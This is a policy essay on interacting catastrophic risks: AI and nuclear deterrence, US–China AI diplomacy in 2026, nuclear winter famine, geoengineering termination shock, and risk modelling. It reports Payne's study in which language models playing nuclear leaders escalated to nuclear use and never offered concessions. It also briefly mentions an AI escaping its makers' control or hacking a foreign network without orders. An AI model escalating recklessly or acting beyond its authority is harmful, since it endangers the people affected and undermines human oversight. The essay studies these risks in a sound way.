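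A leader's decision to attack a rival's AI project would depend heavily on what she believed about the rival's progress. Suppose a president thinks the rival has a 30% chance of gaining a decisive lead, and considers that as bad as a nuclear war, which she scores as a loss of 100. Her expected loss from waiting is then 30. An attack would certainly end the project but has a 20% chance of leading to nuclear war, so its expected loss is 20, and she attacks. If the rival's true chance of a decisive lead was only 5%, the expected loss from waiting was 5, and by attacking she has made it four times as large. Prospect theory suggests she would be even more tempted to attack, since falling behind feels like a loss.

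*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of competition to build human-level AI, accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down but objects that it relies on threats of military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a serious problem for the proposal because every government has an incentive to improve its defences against hackers.

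Governments would also have difficulty knowing when to sabotage a rival's AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a stable balance would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. Better algorithms don't show up in satellite photographs, as data centres do. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development partly because governments couldn't verify it, yet deterrence by sabotage needs much of the same information. They expect spies to supply it, and say that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most companies' projects.

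The precedents also offer limited reassurance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapon work and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Neither Germany nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China could. Covert sabotage also didn't end the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged equipment at Natanz around 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed the same site in June 2025.

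### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A state that expects to lose its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to use them early. Most nuclear-armed states reduce this danger by hiding some of their weapons, usually in submarines or on mobile missile launchers. As long as some would survive an attack, the state can wait.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could reveal where submarines are and might locate mobile launchers too. An attacker could then hope to destroy most of its opponent's nuclear weapons on the ground or at sea and use missile defences against the rest.

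If a country has four submarines on patrol and an enemy has an even chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the enemy will find all four only 6% of the time. If the chance of finding each rises to 90%, it will find all four 66% of the time. Retaliation therefore looks secure until detection becomes very good, and then quickly becomes doubtful. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a method that finds one submarine will probably find others like it. Britain usually has only one submarine on patrol, so an enemy would need to find only that one.

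A government that feared losing its submarines could keep its other forces on higher alert, build more warheads, or let commanders launch without further orders if they lost contact with the capital. Each response increases the danger of war, even if the rival can't find the submarines. In the Arctic, this fear could add to the worry that melting ice already causes Russian commanders.

However, Hendrycks and colleagues present these weapons as possibilities and don't estimate when they might arrive. Light and radio waves travel only a short distance through seawater, so detecting a submarine still requires sensors in the right places. Better software can pick out a faint signal only if a sensor recorded it. Navies can also use quieter submarines and decoys. Hendrycks and colleagues also list the possibility of an AI system that generates elaborate deceptions. Such a system might help a state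 hide its forces as well as confuse an enemy.

### Faster warnings and less time to think

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

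Better software might have recognised the sunlight, but it could also make officers less willing to question the next alarm. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Roughly 99 of every 100 alarms are then false. Making false alarms ten times rarer would still leave ten for every real one. If leaders trusted the improved system so much that they became twenty times as likely to act on a false alarm, the danger of accidental war would double.

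Commanders may also want AI because it is fast. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or worsen a war. This gap weakens most warnings about AI and military decisions.

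### Nuclear crises played by language models

In the most detailed experiment on AI judgement in a nuclear crisis, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed superpowers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). The three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

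On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an officer acting without permission, and it told only the side whose choice it had replaced.

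At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side explicitly threatened to use strategic nuclear weapons, which are meant for striking an enemy's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's games in which that model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signals | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Full nuclear war |
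|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser option and the accident rule raised it to full war.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, often by escalating sharply near the end. In one game about the survival of a regime, it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "controlled". An accident turned the campaign into full nuclear war. This looks like gambling for resurrection, since the model took its largest risk when it was about to lose anyway. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines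 came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

In 21 games, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. When a model made a nuclear move, which happened 268 times, its opponent reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

These results are weak evidence about how governments would behave. The states were fictional, the game ended with a winner, and nobody died. The models had no voters, generals or families to consider. Their training data also included much Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and their instructions could include lines such as "this opportunity may not come again". Real leaders have faced several nuclear crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. Running thousands more games would measure the models' behaviour more precisely,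 but wouldn't make the game more like a real crisis.

Earlier experiments cited by Payne had similar limits. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several older models tended to escalate simple conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models may behave differently again.

Payne's results are more useful as a warning about AI advice to leaders. He says nobody is proposing to let a language model launch missiles, but defence ministries are already exploring AI for analysis and planning. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis with concessions, which no model in Payne's games chose. If a president relied on similar models for a list of options during a short crisis, the list might leave out concessions, even if they could end the crisis.

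### Unemployment, false information and mysterious cyberattacks

AI could also affect nuclear danger through ordinary politics. Hendrycks and colleagues treat rapid automation as a threat to political stability that governments should counter. In Kasirzadeh's thought experiment about 2040, job losses and fake content help lead to war.

Unemployment may increase support for strong leaders. Leaders who fear losing office tend to start fewer crises if they can expect to retire safely, so unemployment caused by AI might be more dangerous in a country whose ruler fears a coup. No study has tested this directly.

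Confusion over cyberattacks could lead to war more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a state could misread an attack on an AI project and escalate needlessly. They also point out that the results of AI training are hard to predict even without sabotage, which makes sabotage harder to detect. For the same reason, a government could mistake an ordinary software fault for an attack. If an AI system broke into a foreign network without orders, the victim might blame the government of the country where the system was built.

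Such disputes would be most dangerous when leaders already expect an attack. During a confrontation over Taiwan, they could see a failed training run as the start of a war, whereas in a quiet year they might investigate it.

### How AI could prevent a war

AI could calm leaders by helping to rule out false alarms of a missile attack. A system that combined satellite, radar and seismic data could do this within seconds, leaving leaders more of the few minutes they have to think. If the system also made officers more confident that no missiles were coming, they would have less reason to put forces on alert. Trusting the system too much is dangerous, but training can reduce that danger, and governments can require confirmation from a separate source.

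AI could also help enemies check each other's promises. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect the code at data centres and report only whether a project broke an agreed limit. A human inspector might learn military or commercial secrets and couldn't forget them. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Similar software could search satellite images for new missile silos, which would be valuable now that New START has expired. However, a system that can count mobile launchers to verify a treaty can also help to target them, so this use might bring back the fear of a surprise attack.

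Forecasting might also help. Payne argues that researchers could use models to play thousands of simulated crises and look for weaknesses in alliances and deterrence, once they know where the models' reasoning differs from people's. Before trying an apparently firm response on a real opponent, a minister could find out that it usually leads to escalation.

Shared fear may be the strongest reason for optimism. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences because each side's defences made the other fear that it couldn't retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of sabotage could likewise delay superintelligence and give governments time to agree on inspections. Another reason for restraint is that an AI system that escaped its makers' control could harm the country that built it along with everyone else.

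Leaders will hold back on AI only if they fear it more than they fear falling behind. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable level of that risk at three in a million. They think a government that believes it would otherwise be defeated might accept a far higher chance of losing control of its AI.

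### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

Events in 2026 were an early test of whether fear would lead to restraint. In September, at the end of a state visit by Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the channel to the nuclear hotline, and noted that in the weeks before the announcement, prominent people in technology and politics had increasingly called for stricter rules.

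Some of those people ran AI companies. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted the industry to coordinate its pace and governments to cooperate, which Anthropic couldn't achieve alone. In November, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned that people would struggle to keep control of AI far more capable than themselves, VOA reported.

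The US and Chinese governments kept talking. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026) reports that their militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea. The military talks show that the two countries can discuss dangerous accidents while they compete, though neither meeting was specifically about AI.

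After Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But the new agreement didn't appear in any written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, noted that China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits. It also raised the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Human involvement wouldn't guarantee careful review, since a tired officer might have only two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation.

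The incident channel is similarly vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it isn't clear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. It isn't yet known what, if anything, that round produced.

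On 16 November the United States announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures (Head Topics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The chip rules could delay a dangerous Chinese system, but they could also make Chinese leaders more afraid of falling permanently behind, and that fear makes sabotage attractive.

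So far, shared fear has led the US and Chinese governments to talk, but neither has accepted a limit that would slow its own AI projects. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If cooperation depends on the two leaders getting along, it could end when either leaves office.

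### Evidence that could settle it

Governments could test AI advice in crisis exercises. Former ministers and officers would face the same confrontation, half with an AI adviser and half with only human staff, and some exercises in each group would include a false alarm. If the teams with AI recognised more false alarms, considered more concessions and took no less time over irreversible decisions, that would support the idea that AI has a calming effect. If they accepted aggressive recommendations more quickly, Payne's results would look more relevant to real governments. Engineers could also run warning software on data from past false alarms and missile tests, then check whether officers can still spot its mistakes.

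Navies are unlikely to reveal how often they find each other's submarines, so outsiders would have to look for signs that states are worried. If better detection is making states less confident that they could retaliate, those with few submarines should be among the first to disperse their forces, raise alert levels or give commanders more freedom to launch. Researchers would need to compare the timing of these changes with that of other possible causes, especially the end of arms control treaties.

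The US–China channel will be tested more publicly if an AI system in one country damages something in the other. It would be encouraging if the first government reported the incident within hours and the second accepted its explanation. The channel would have failed if the second government learned of the damage from its own spies or treated the alert as cover for an attack. The channel will help less with covert sabotage, because a government that has secretly ruined a rival's AI project has little reason to admit it.

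## Would one catastrophe make leaders more likely to cause another?

A disaster can lead to dangerous decisions as well as result from them. If two countries fought a nuclear war, leaders everywhere else might soon face a food shortage, and they could share what was left, hoard it or fight over it. If governments had already begun cooling the planet artificially, the survivors would also have to maintain the cooling.

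### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion can set a large part of a city alight at once. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, and its rising air carries soot many kilometres up. Rain and snow remove soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks. But soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the weather, and sunlight warms the dark particles, which makes them rise further. They can stay up for years, spread around the world and block sunlight. Recent forest fires in Canada and Australia sent soot to these heights, though at most about 20,000 tonnes.

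In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the effects of 5 million tonnes or more of soot from a nuclear war. In their five smaller scenarios India and Pakistan fight each other, and in the largest Russia fights the United States and its allies.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year two |
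|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The three wars with 250 weapons differ in how powerful the weapons are. Even the smallest war would reduce the calories from the main crops by 7% for five years, a bigger fall than any since records began in 1961. The largest war would reduce production by about 90%.

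The famine figures depend heavily on what governments do. Xia and colleagues assume that all international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people. They also assume that each country feeds as many people as it can keep alive and gives the rest nothing. The estimates leave out hardier crops and new foods such as seaweed, which would reduce deaths, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase them.

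Even without a war and with normal harvests, ending trade would be deadly, leaving about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food. That is more than in the smallest war, because only the war estimate counts animal feed diverted to people. If countries shared food equally after the smallest war, everyone would have enough, so the deaths in that scenario come from how governments distribute food. After the largest war, there would be too little food for everyone, however it was shared.

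### How much soot would rise high enough

Scientists largely agree that this much soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) describes a split between university and civilian government scientists, who mostly expect severe cooling, and scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, who mostly doubt it. In 2018, for example, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos calculated that most of the soot from a war between India and Pakistan would stay too low to cause lasting cooling. Critics replied that Reisner's team had modelled an area with too little to burn.

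Ross thinks institutional interests have influenced the weapons laboratories, because a first strike is harder to justify if the resulting cold would ruin the attacker. Such influence might explain some of the hostility between the two groups, but it doesn't show whose estimate is right.

The most recent major assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), didn't settle the dispute. The committee ran no models of its own. It found large uncertainties about how much of a modern city would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how much soot would be washed out by rain on the way up. It also noted that some earlier studies had assumed a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. Xia's table is therefore better evidence for the effects of a given amount of soot than for those of a given war. Ross expects a United Nations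 scientific panel to report in 2027.

### Export bans in 2008 and 2022

Governments have tried to shield their own consumers during much smaller shortages. In the food crisis of 2008, export bans cut rice supplies, and importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy. The price of Thai rice roughly tripled within months, even though the world's rice harvest was the largest on record up to then. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson later estimated that governments' attempts to shield consumers caused 45% of the rise in rice prices and about 30% of the rise in wheat prices.

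In 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine interrupted grain shipments from the Black Sea. India had offered to help fill the gap, but a heatwave damaged its wheat crop, and in May it banned most wheat exports. Wheat prices in Chicago rose by about 6% on the next trading day. Indonesia, the largest exporter of palm oil, had stopped exporting it in April to lower the price of cooking oil at home. It lifted the ban after about three weeks, partly because its farmers protested that they couldn't sell their crop.

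Both governments put people at home ahead of foreigners, who don't vote in their elections. A ban can also look sensible to each government even when bans harm all of them, because a country that keeps exporting while others stop may lose its food to richer buyers. Still, Xia and colleagues assume a total end to trade, which would go far beyond anything that happened in either crisis. The bans are good evidence that leaders hoard food under pressure, but not that they go to war over it.

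### Famine in countries with nuclear weapons

A war in South Asia could starve nuclear-armed countries that took no part in it. In the scenario where the war produces 27 million tonnes of soot, the food available in the second year falls by 91% in North Korea, 81% in Russia, 60% in China and 33% in the United States. A ruler in Pyongyang or Moscow might then expect to be violently overthrown, and leaders seem most willing to gamble when they expect that. Such a ruler could decide that threatening a neighbour that still had grain was better than waiting.

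The closest precedent, North Korea's famine in the 1990s, is more reassuring. It killed at least several hundred thousand people, but Kim Jong Il did not start a war. He accepted food from the United States, South Korea and Japan, though he also kept developing weapons. However, those donors had food to spare, and after a nuclear war they might not. Hunger would make it harder for an army to invade and hold farmland, but it would do much less to prevent a missile launch.

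### Why one state might cool the planet alone

Solar geoengineering might tempt a government whose people were dying of heat. In the most discussed version, jets would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, imitating the effect of a large volcanic eruption. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) estimates that a very large programme would cost about $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run. A large state could pay that alone. The particles would start cooling the planet quickly, whereas cutting emissions enough to stop warming takes decades and requires action by most of the world's economies.

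*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a scenario in which hot countries in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa start such a programme together. Russia might object, because warmth could help its farms and open its Arctic waters to shipping and drilling. Baum and his co-authors think the dispute could contribute to a major war. If the rains then failed somewhere, the government there might blame the programme, and scientists could find it hard to prove otherwise.

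Opponents might also develop ways to cancel the cooling. In *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, Parker, Horton and Keith (2018) suggest that this ability could deter a state from acting alone but also make relations between states less stable. Since no state has tried to cool the planet, nobody knows which is more likely.

### What would happen if the cooling stopped

The particles would hide the warming effect of greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If the flights stopped, the share of particles still in the stratosphere after t years would be roughly

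$$e^{-t},$$

or 92% after a month and half after about eight months. Temperatures would respond more slowly still, because the oceans take time to warm. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, an explainer from an information site on solar geoengineering, cites a finding that a one-year interruption would cost a large programme about 20% of its cooling, which would soon return once flights resumed.

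A permanent stop could be much worse. Baum and colleagues cite simulations in which temperatures rise by about 2°C in a decade, ten times the rate at the time they wrote. The size of this "termination shock" depends on how much warming the programme had been offsetting. Parker and Irvine estimate that suddenly ending 0.4°C of cooling would add about 0.2°C of warming per decade. Phasing out a larger programme slowly enough to match that rate would take fifty years for each degree of cooling.

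### The double catastrophe

Baum and colleagues ask what would happen if a pandemic or a nuclear war made it impossible to keep the programme going. The survivors would be farming with little fuel or fertiliser when the temperature began to climb. The climate might change too quickly for them to know what to plant or to have the right seeds. After a nuclear war, they could face years of cold followed by rapid heating. Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction, but they describe a possible scenario without estimating how likely it is.

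Whether geoengineering would raise or lower the total danger depends on the chance of another disaster. Suppose a geoengineering programme removes a 0.1% chance of warming permanently destroying civilisation. If there is a 10% chance that another disaster ends the programme, and a 2% chance that the resulting sudden warming then prevents recovery, the programme adds a risk of 0.2%, twice what it removes. If the chance of the other disaster is only 2%, the added risk is 0.04%, and the programme makes civilisation safer.

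Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, regard this latent risk as perhaps the largest danger of solar geoengineering. They think its known ecological effects are unlikely to be catastrophic by themselves. They cite a model that puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. Over the fifty years needed to phase out one degree of cooling, the chance of at least one such war would be

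$$1 - 0.991^{50} \approx 36\%.$$

This is only one estimate, and a war might not end the flights everywhere. But a programme that has to run for decades is exposed to many disasters that a short one would avoid.

### Whether other states could restart it

Parker and Irvine think simple precautions would prevent a termination shock in all but the most extreme disasters. A large programme would need hundreds of aircraft, probably flying from many airfields, so an attack on a few bases wouldn't stop it. If several powerful states kept spare equipment, any of them could take over during the months before temperatures rose much, so no leader could end the programme alone.

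Baum and colleagues partly agree. They think neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 flu would have stopped a broad international cooling programme, because countries such as the United States kept their industries. The economic model in *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) assumes that nobody ever restarts the cooling, so it is useful for studying a permanent stop but not for estimating how likely one is.

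Tang and Kemp doubt that leaders would restart the programme just because it was cheap and sensible. They point out that three billion extra doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have been worth about $17.4 trillion and cost at most $120 billion, yet governments didn't pay for enough doses. Leaders recovering from a nuclear war would also have more urgent problems. A severe solar storm could damage aircraft and electronics in many countries at once, so spreading the equipment around the world might not protect it.

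The vaccine comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of the benefit of extra doses would have gone to people in other countries. A state that restarted the cooling would protect itself and wouldn't need anyone else's agreement. After a nuclear war, soot could also delay the warming and give survivors more time. Parker and Irvine's answer is therefore convincing for a coup, a regional war or a pandemic like COVID-19, but much weaker for a disaster that leaves no country able to maintain a fleet of jets.

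### When disasters bring people together

Sociologists who study earthquakes and floods have long found that mass panic is rare and that neighbours carry out many of the first rescues. Officials sometimes behave worse because they expect panic. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans ordered most of the city's police to stop searching for survivors and deal instead with looting, which early reports had exaggerated.

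Rival governments can help each other too. In August 1999 an earthquake killed more than 17,000 people in Turkey, and Greece sent rescuers. Turkey did the same when an earthquake struck Athens the next month. That December Greece dropped its opposition to Turkey becoming a candidate for the European Union. But the two countries' foreign ministers had started talks before the first earthquake. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the Indonesian government and rebels in Aceh made peace, while Sri Lanka, which the tsunami also devastated, was back at war within two years. In *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012), Ilan Kelman concludes from many such cases that a disaster can speed up diplomacy that is already under way but rarely starts it.

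Leaders have also cooperated over food. Rice prices began to fall in 2008 after the United States agreed to let Japan sell some of the rice it had imported and stored. In July 2022 Russia, while at war with Ukraine, accepted a deal brokered by Turkey and the United Nations that let Ukrainian grain leave by sea. Nearly 33 million tonnes left before Russia withdrew a year later.

### Leaders after a global catastrophe

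Nobody has seen how modern leaders behave after a global catastrophe. In every recent disaster, most of the world's farms, factories and governments were still working, so others could send help and leaders could gain from accepting it.

The Black Death was the last disaster to kill about a tenth of humanity. England and France extended a truce when it arrived, then returned to full-scale war in 1355. In Strasbourg, the city council tried to protect Jews, whom many people accused of causing the plague by poisoning wells. In February 1349, before the plague had reached the city, the guilds overthrew the council, and the new rulers had hundreds of Jews burned alive. Fear of a catastrophe clearly replaced cautious leaders with murderous ones in Strasbourg, but medieval kings and councils are a poor guide to what a president with nuclear weapons would do.

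## How combined risk is modelled, and how far the models can be trusted

No modern society has been through a global catastrophe, so any figure for the combined risk has to come from estimates of the separate risks, causal diagrams, hypothetical scenarios or expert opinion. Some of the work is simple arithmetic, though the results can be surprising.

### Correlation and cause have different effects

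Suppose that nuclear war, climate change and AI each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, a round figure chosen for illustration. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%,$$

and the chance of all three is 0.1%. Now suppose they always happen together or not at all. Each still has a 10% chance, but the chance of at least one falls to 10%, while the chance of all three rises to 10%.

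Correlation alone therefore concentrates the same number of disasters in fewer, worse centuries. Similarly, in the earlier example of reckless leaders, sharing a leader makes a nuclear crisis and an AI disaster more likely to coincide, but slightly lowers the chance that a term has at least one of them, from 5.5% to 5.4%.

A causal link raises the individual risks. Suppose a nuclear war would increase the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 30%, perhaps because frightened governments would drop their safety rules. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe becomes

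$$0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 12\%,$$

and the chance of both disasters triples, from 1% to 3%. But the chance of at least one of the two stays at 19%, because the extra AI catastrophes happen only in centuries that have already had a nuclear war.

When one catastrophe triggers another, a century that was already bad gets worse, but the chance that a century has any catastrophe stays the same. That chance rises only if something smaller, such as a food shortage or an election, raises the risk. The argument about leaders is that smaller events like these raise it, so it could matter even if no catastrophe ever caused another.

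### A worked chain from hardship to war

The following figures are invented. Under most leaders a country has a 0.5% chance each year of entering a nuclear war. Hardliners double that to 1%, and they govern a quarter of the time. The average yearly risk is

$$0.25 \times 1\% + 0.75 \times 0.5\% = 0.625\%.$$

Hardship then raises the hardliners' share of the time in office from 25% to 30%, and the risk becomes

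$$0.30 \times 1\% + 0.70 \times 0.5\% = 0.650\%.$$

That is an increase of 4%, or one extra war every 4,000 years. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one war would rise from 26.9% to 27.8%.

Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumption | Risk before hardship | Risk after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 0.625% | 0.650% | +4% |
| Hardliners are ten times as dangerous as others, not twice | 1.625% | 1.850% | +14% |
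| Hardliners' share rises to 50%, not 30% | 0.625% | 0.750% | +20% |
| Both of these changes | 1.625% | 2.750% | +69% |
| Original chain, and hardship makes every leader 20% more likely to go to war | 0.625% | 0.780% | +25% |
| Original chain, and hardship makes the other leaders 10% less likely to go to war | 0.625% | 0.615% | −2% |

Assuming hardliners are more dangerous has a limited effect on the result. Even if they caused every war, raising their share from 25% to 30% would increase the risk by only a fifth, because there would be a fifth more of them. The risk would rise a lot only if hardship changed who governs much more often, or changed how leaders of all kinds behave.

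The last row matters because Chiozza and Goemans found that insecure leaders started fewer crises. If hardship makes ordinary leaders even slightly more cautious, that can cancel the effect of electing more hardliners.

Five extra percentage points is also a generous assumption if migration is the only cause. The Danish evidence implied that anti-immigration parties would gain about 0.12 points from the extra refugees expected under moderate emissions. In a two-way race, that would change the margin by 0.24 points. If margins are spread evenly between a 10-point win and a 10-point loss, the hardliner's chance of winning would rise by about 1.2 percentage points, and the risk of war would rise by about 1%. This estimate leaves out any national reaction to a sudden crisis, which could have a much larger effect.

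War also involves at least two governments. If hardliners governed each of two rival states 25% of the time, independently, they would be in power in both 6.25% of the time. If they governed each state 30% of the time, that overlap would rise to 9%, a 44% increase. A model of one country would miss this effect, which would be stronger if the same shortage helped hardliners in both countries at once.

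Nobody could check the chain's final estimate against history, because telling a yearly risk of 0.625% from one of 0.650% would take about 1.6 million years of observations at each level. Researchers can test only the separate links, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step in a pathway doesn't automatically support the rest. For example, good evidence that refugee arrivals change how people vote doesn't show that the leaders they elect start wars.

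### When an estimate already includes the indirect route

An analyst who raises an existing estimate of nuclear risk to account for hardship can easily count the hardship twice. Suppose she takes 0.65% from a group of forecasters and raises it by 4% to allow for failed harvests and hardline leaders, which gives 0.676%. If the forecasters had already allowed for both, the estimate should have stayed at 0.65%.

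Estimates based on history have the same problem. The decades since 1945 included droughts, recessions and some reckless leaders, so a crisis rate calculated from that period already includes the average effect of all three. The analyst should add only the extra risk from conditions she expects to be worse than in the past.

Most estimates of risk are published as a single number, without saying which pressures it includes, so nobody can tell how much of the indirect danger still needs to be added. The solution is to ask for two estimates, one with a given pressure and one without it, as in Ord's measure of a risk factor.

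### Causal loop diagrams

Researchers who don't want to guess at probabilities can start by mapping causes. In a causal loop diagram, an arrow joins two variables, with a plus sign if they rise together and a minus sign if one falls as the other rises. A feedback loop is a path of arrows that leads back to the variable where it began. For instance, conflict can ruin harvests, and the resulting hunger can lead to more conflict.

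Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2024) used this method in *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming* to trace how climate change might lead through hunger to a society's collapse. They went through about 3,000 publications and kept 41 studies of the period since 1990. Twenty concerned conflict, twelve emigration and nine starvation. They drew a diagram for each study, which produced about 950 variables and 1,150 links, and then merged similar ones until they had 39 variables and 105 links.

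The thickness of each arrow shows how much evidence there is about that link, and its colour shows what kind. The colours show that researchers have mostly used statistics to study whether hunger leads to conflict, but interviews and surveys to study whether it leads to migration.

The finished diagram contains 32,000 feedback loops, but the number of loops is a poor measure of danger. Three variables that all affect one another form 5 loops, four form 20, and five form 84, however weak the effects are. A thick arrow marks a popular research topic, not necessarily a strong effect.

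Merging the diagrams also required some interpretation. If a study linked world food prices directly to conflict, Richards and colleagues routed the link through national food prices, people's access to food, and hunger. Those steps are plausible, but the original study may not have tested them. Where studies disagreed about a relationship, the researchers used the version that more studies supported. This can hide real differences between places, because a single arrow can't show that heat seems to increase migration from Uganda but reduce it from Burkina Faso.

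Richards and colleagues acknowledge that causes often run in both directions, and that a static diagram can't show delays or sudden changes. They measure collapse by deaths and emigration because institutional breakdown is harder to define consistently. Political instability appears only within a broad group of "institutional risk factors", together with social unrest and inequality, so the diagram barely distinguishes a government that responds to hunger by rationing grain from one that invades its neighbour.

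Researchers can check individual links in the diagram against data from new harvests and conflicts, but not the whole chain, because Richards and colleagues found no recent collapse comparable to the ancient ones. The diagram is most useful as a list of links that need evidence, and the behaviour of leaders is one of the biggest gaps in it.

### Quantitative scenarios to 2075

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024), a Stanford University study, follows 19 indicators, such as world output and trade, from 2025 to 2075. Its five main scenarios are a climate disaster, a world war, runaway AI, an escaped synthetic organism, and a long boom that ends in collapse.

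The study extends each indicator's past trend, then changes its growth rate when a disaster strikes, by 50% for a "high" impact and 30% for a "medium" one. Based on the Great Depression, it assumes that a disaster's effects last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years. To model several disasters together, it makes growth negative and allows very little recovery before 2075. In the worst combination, it also multiplies the damage by 1.1 to 1.3 to represent disasters making one another worse.

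With these inputs, the world recovers from almost any single disaster within 25 years. Several disasters close together around 2050 cause a depression with no visible recovery by 2075. With the multiplier, three to five disasters put humanity on what the study calls a path towards extinction.

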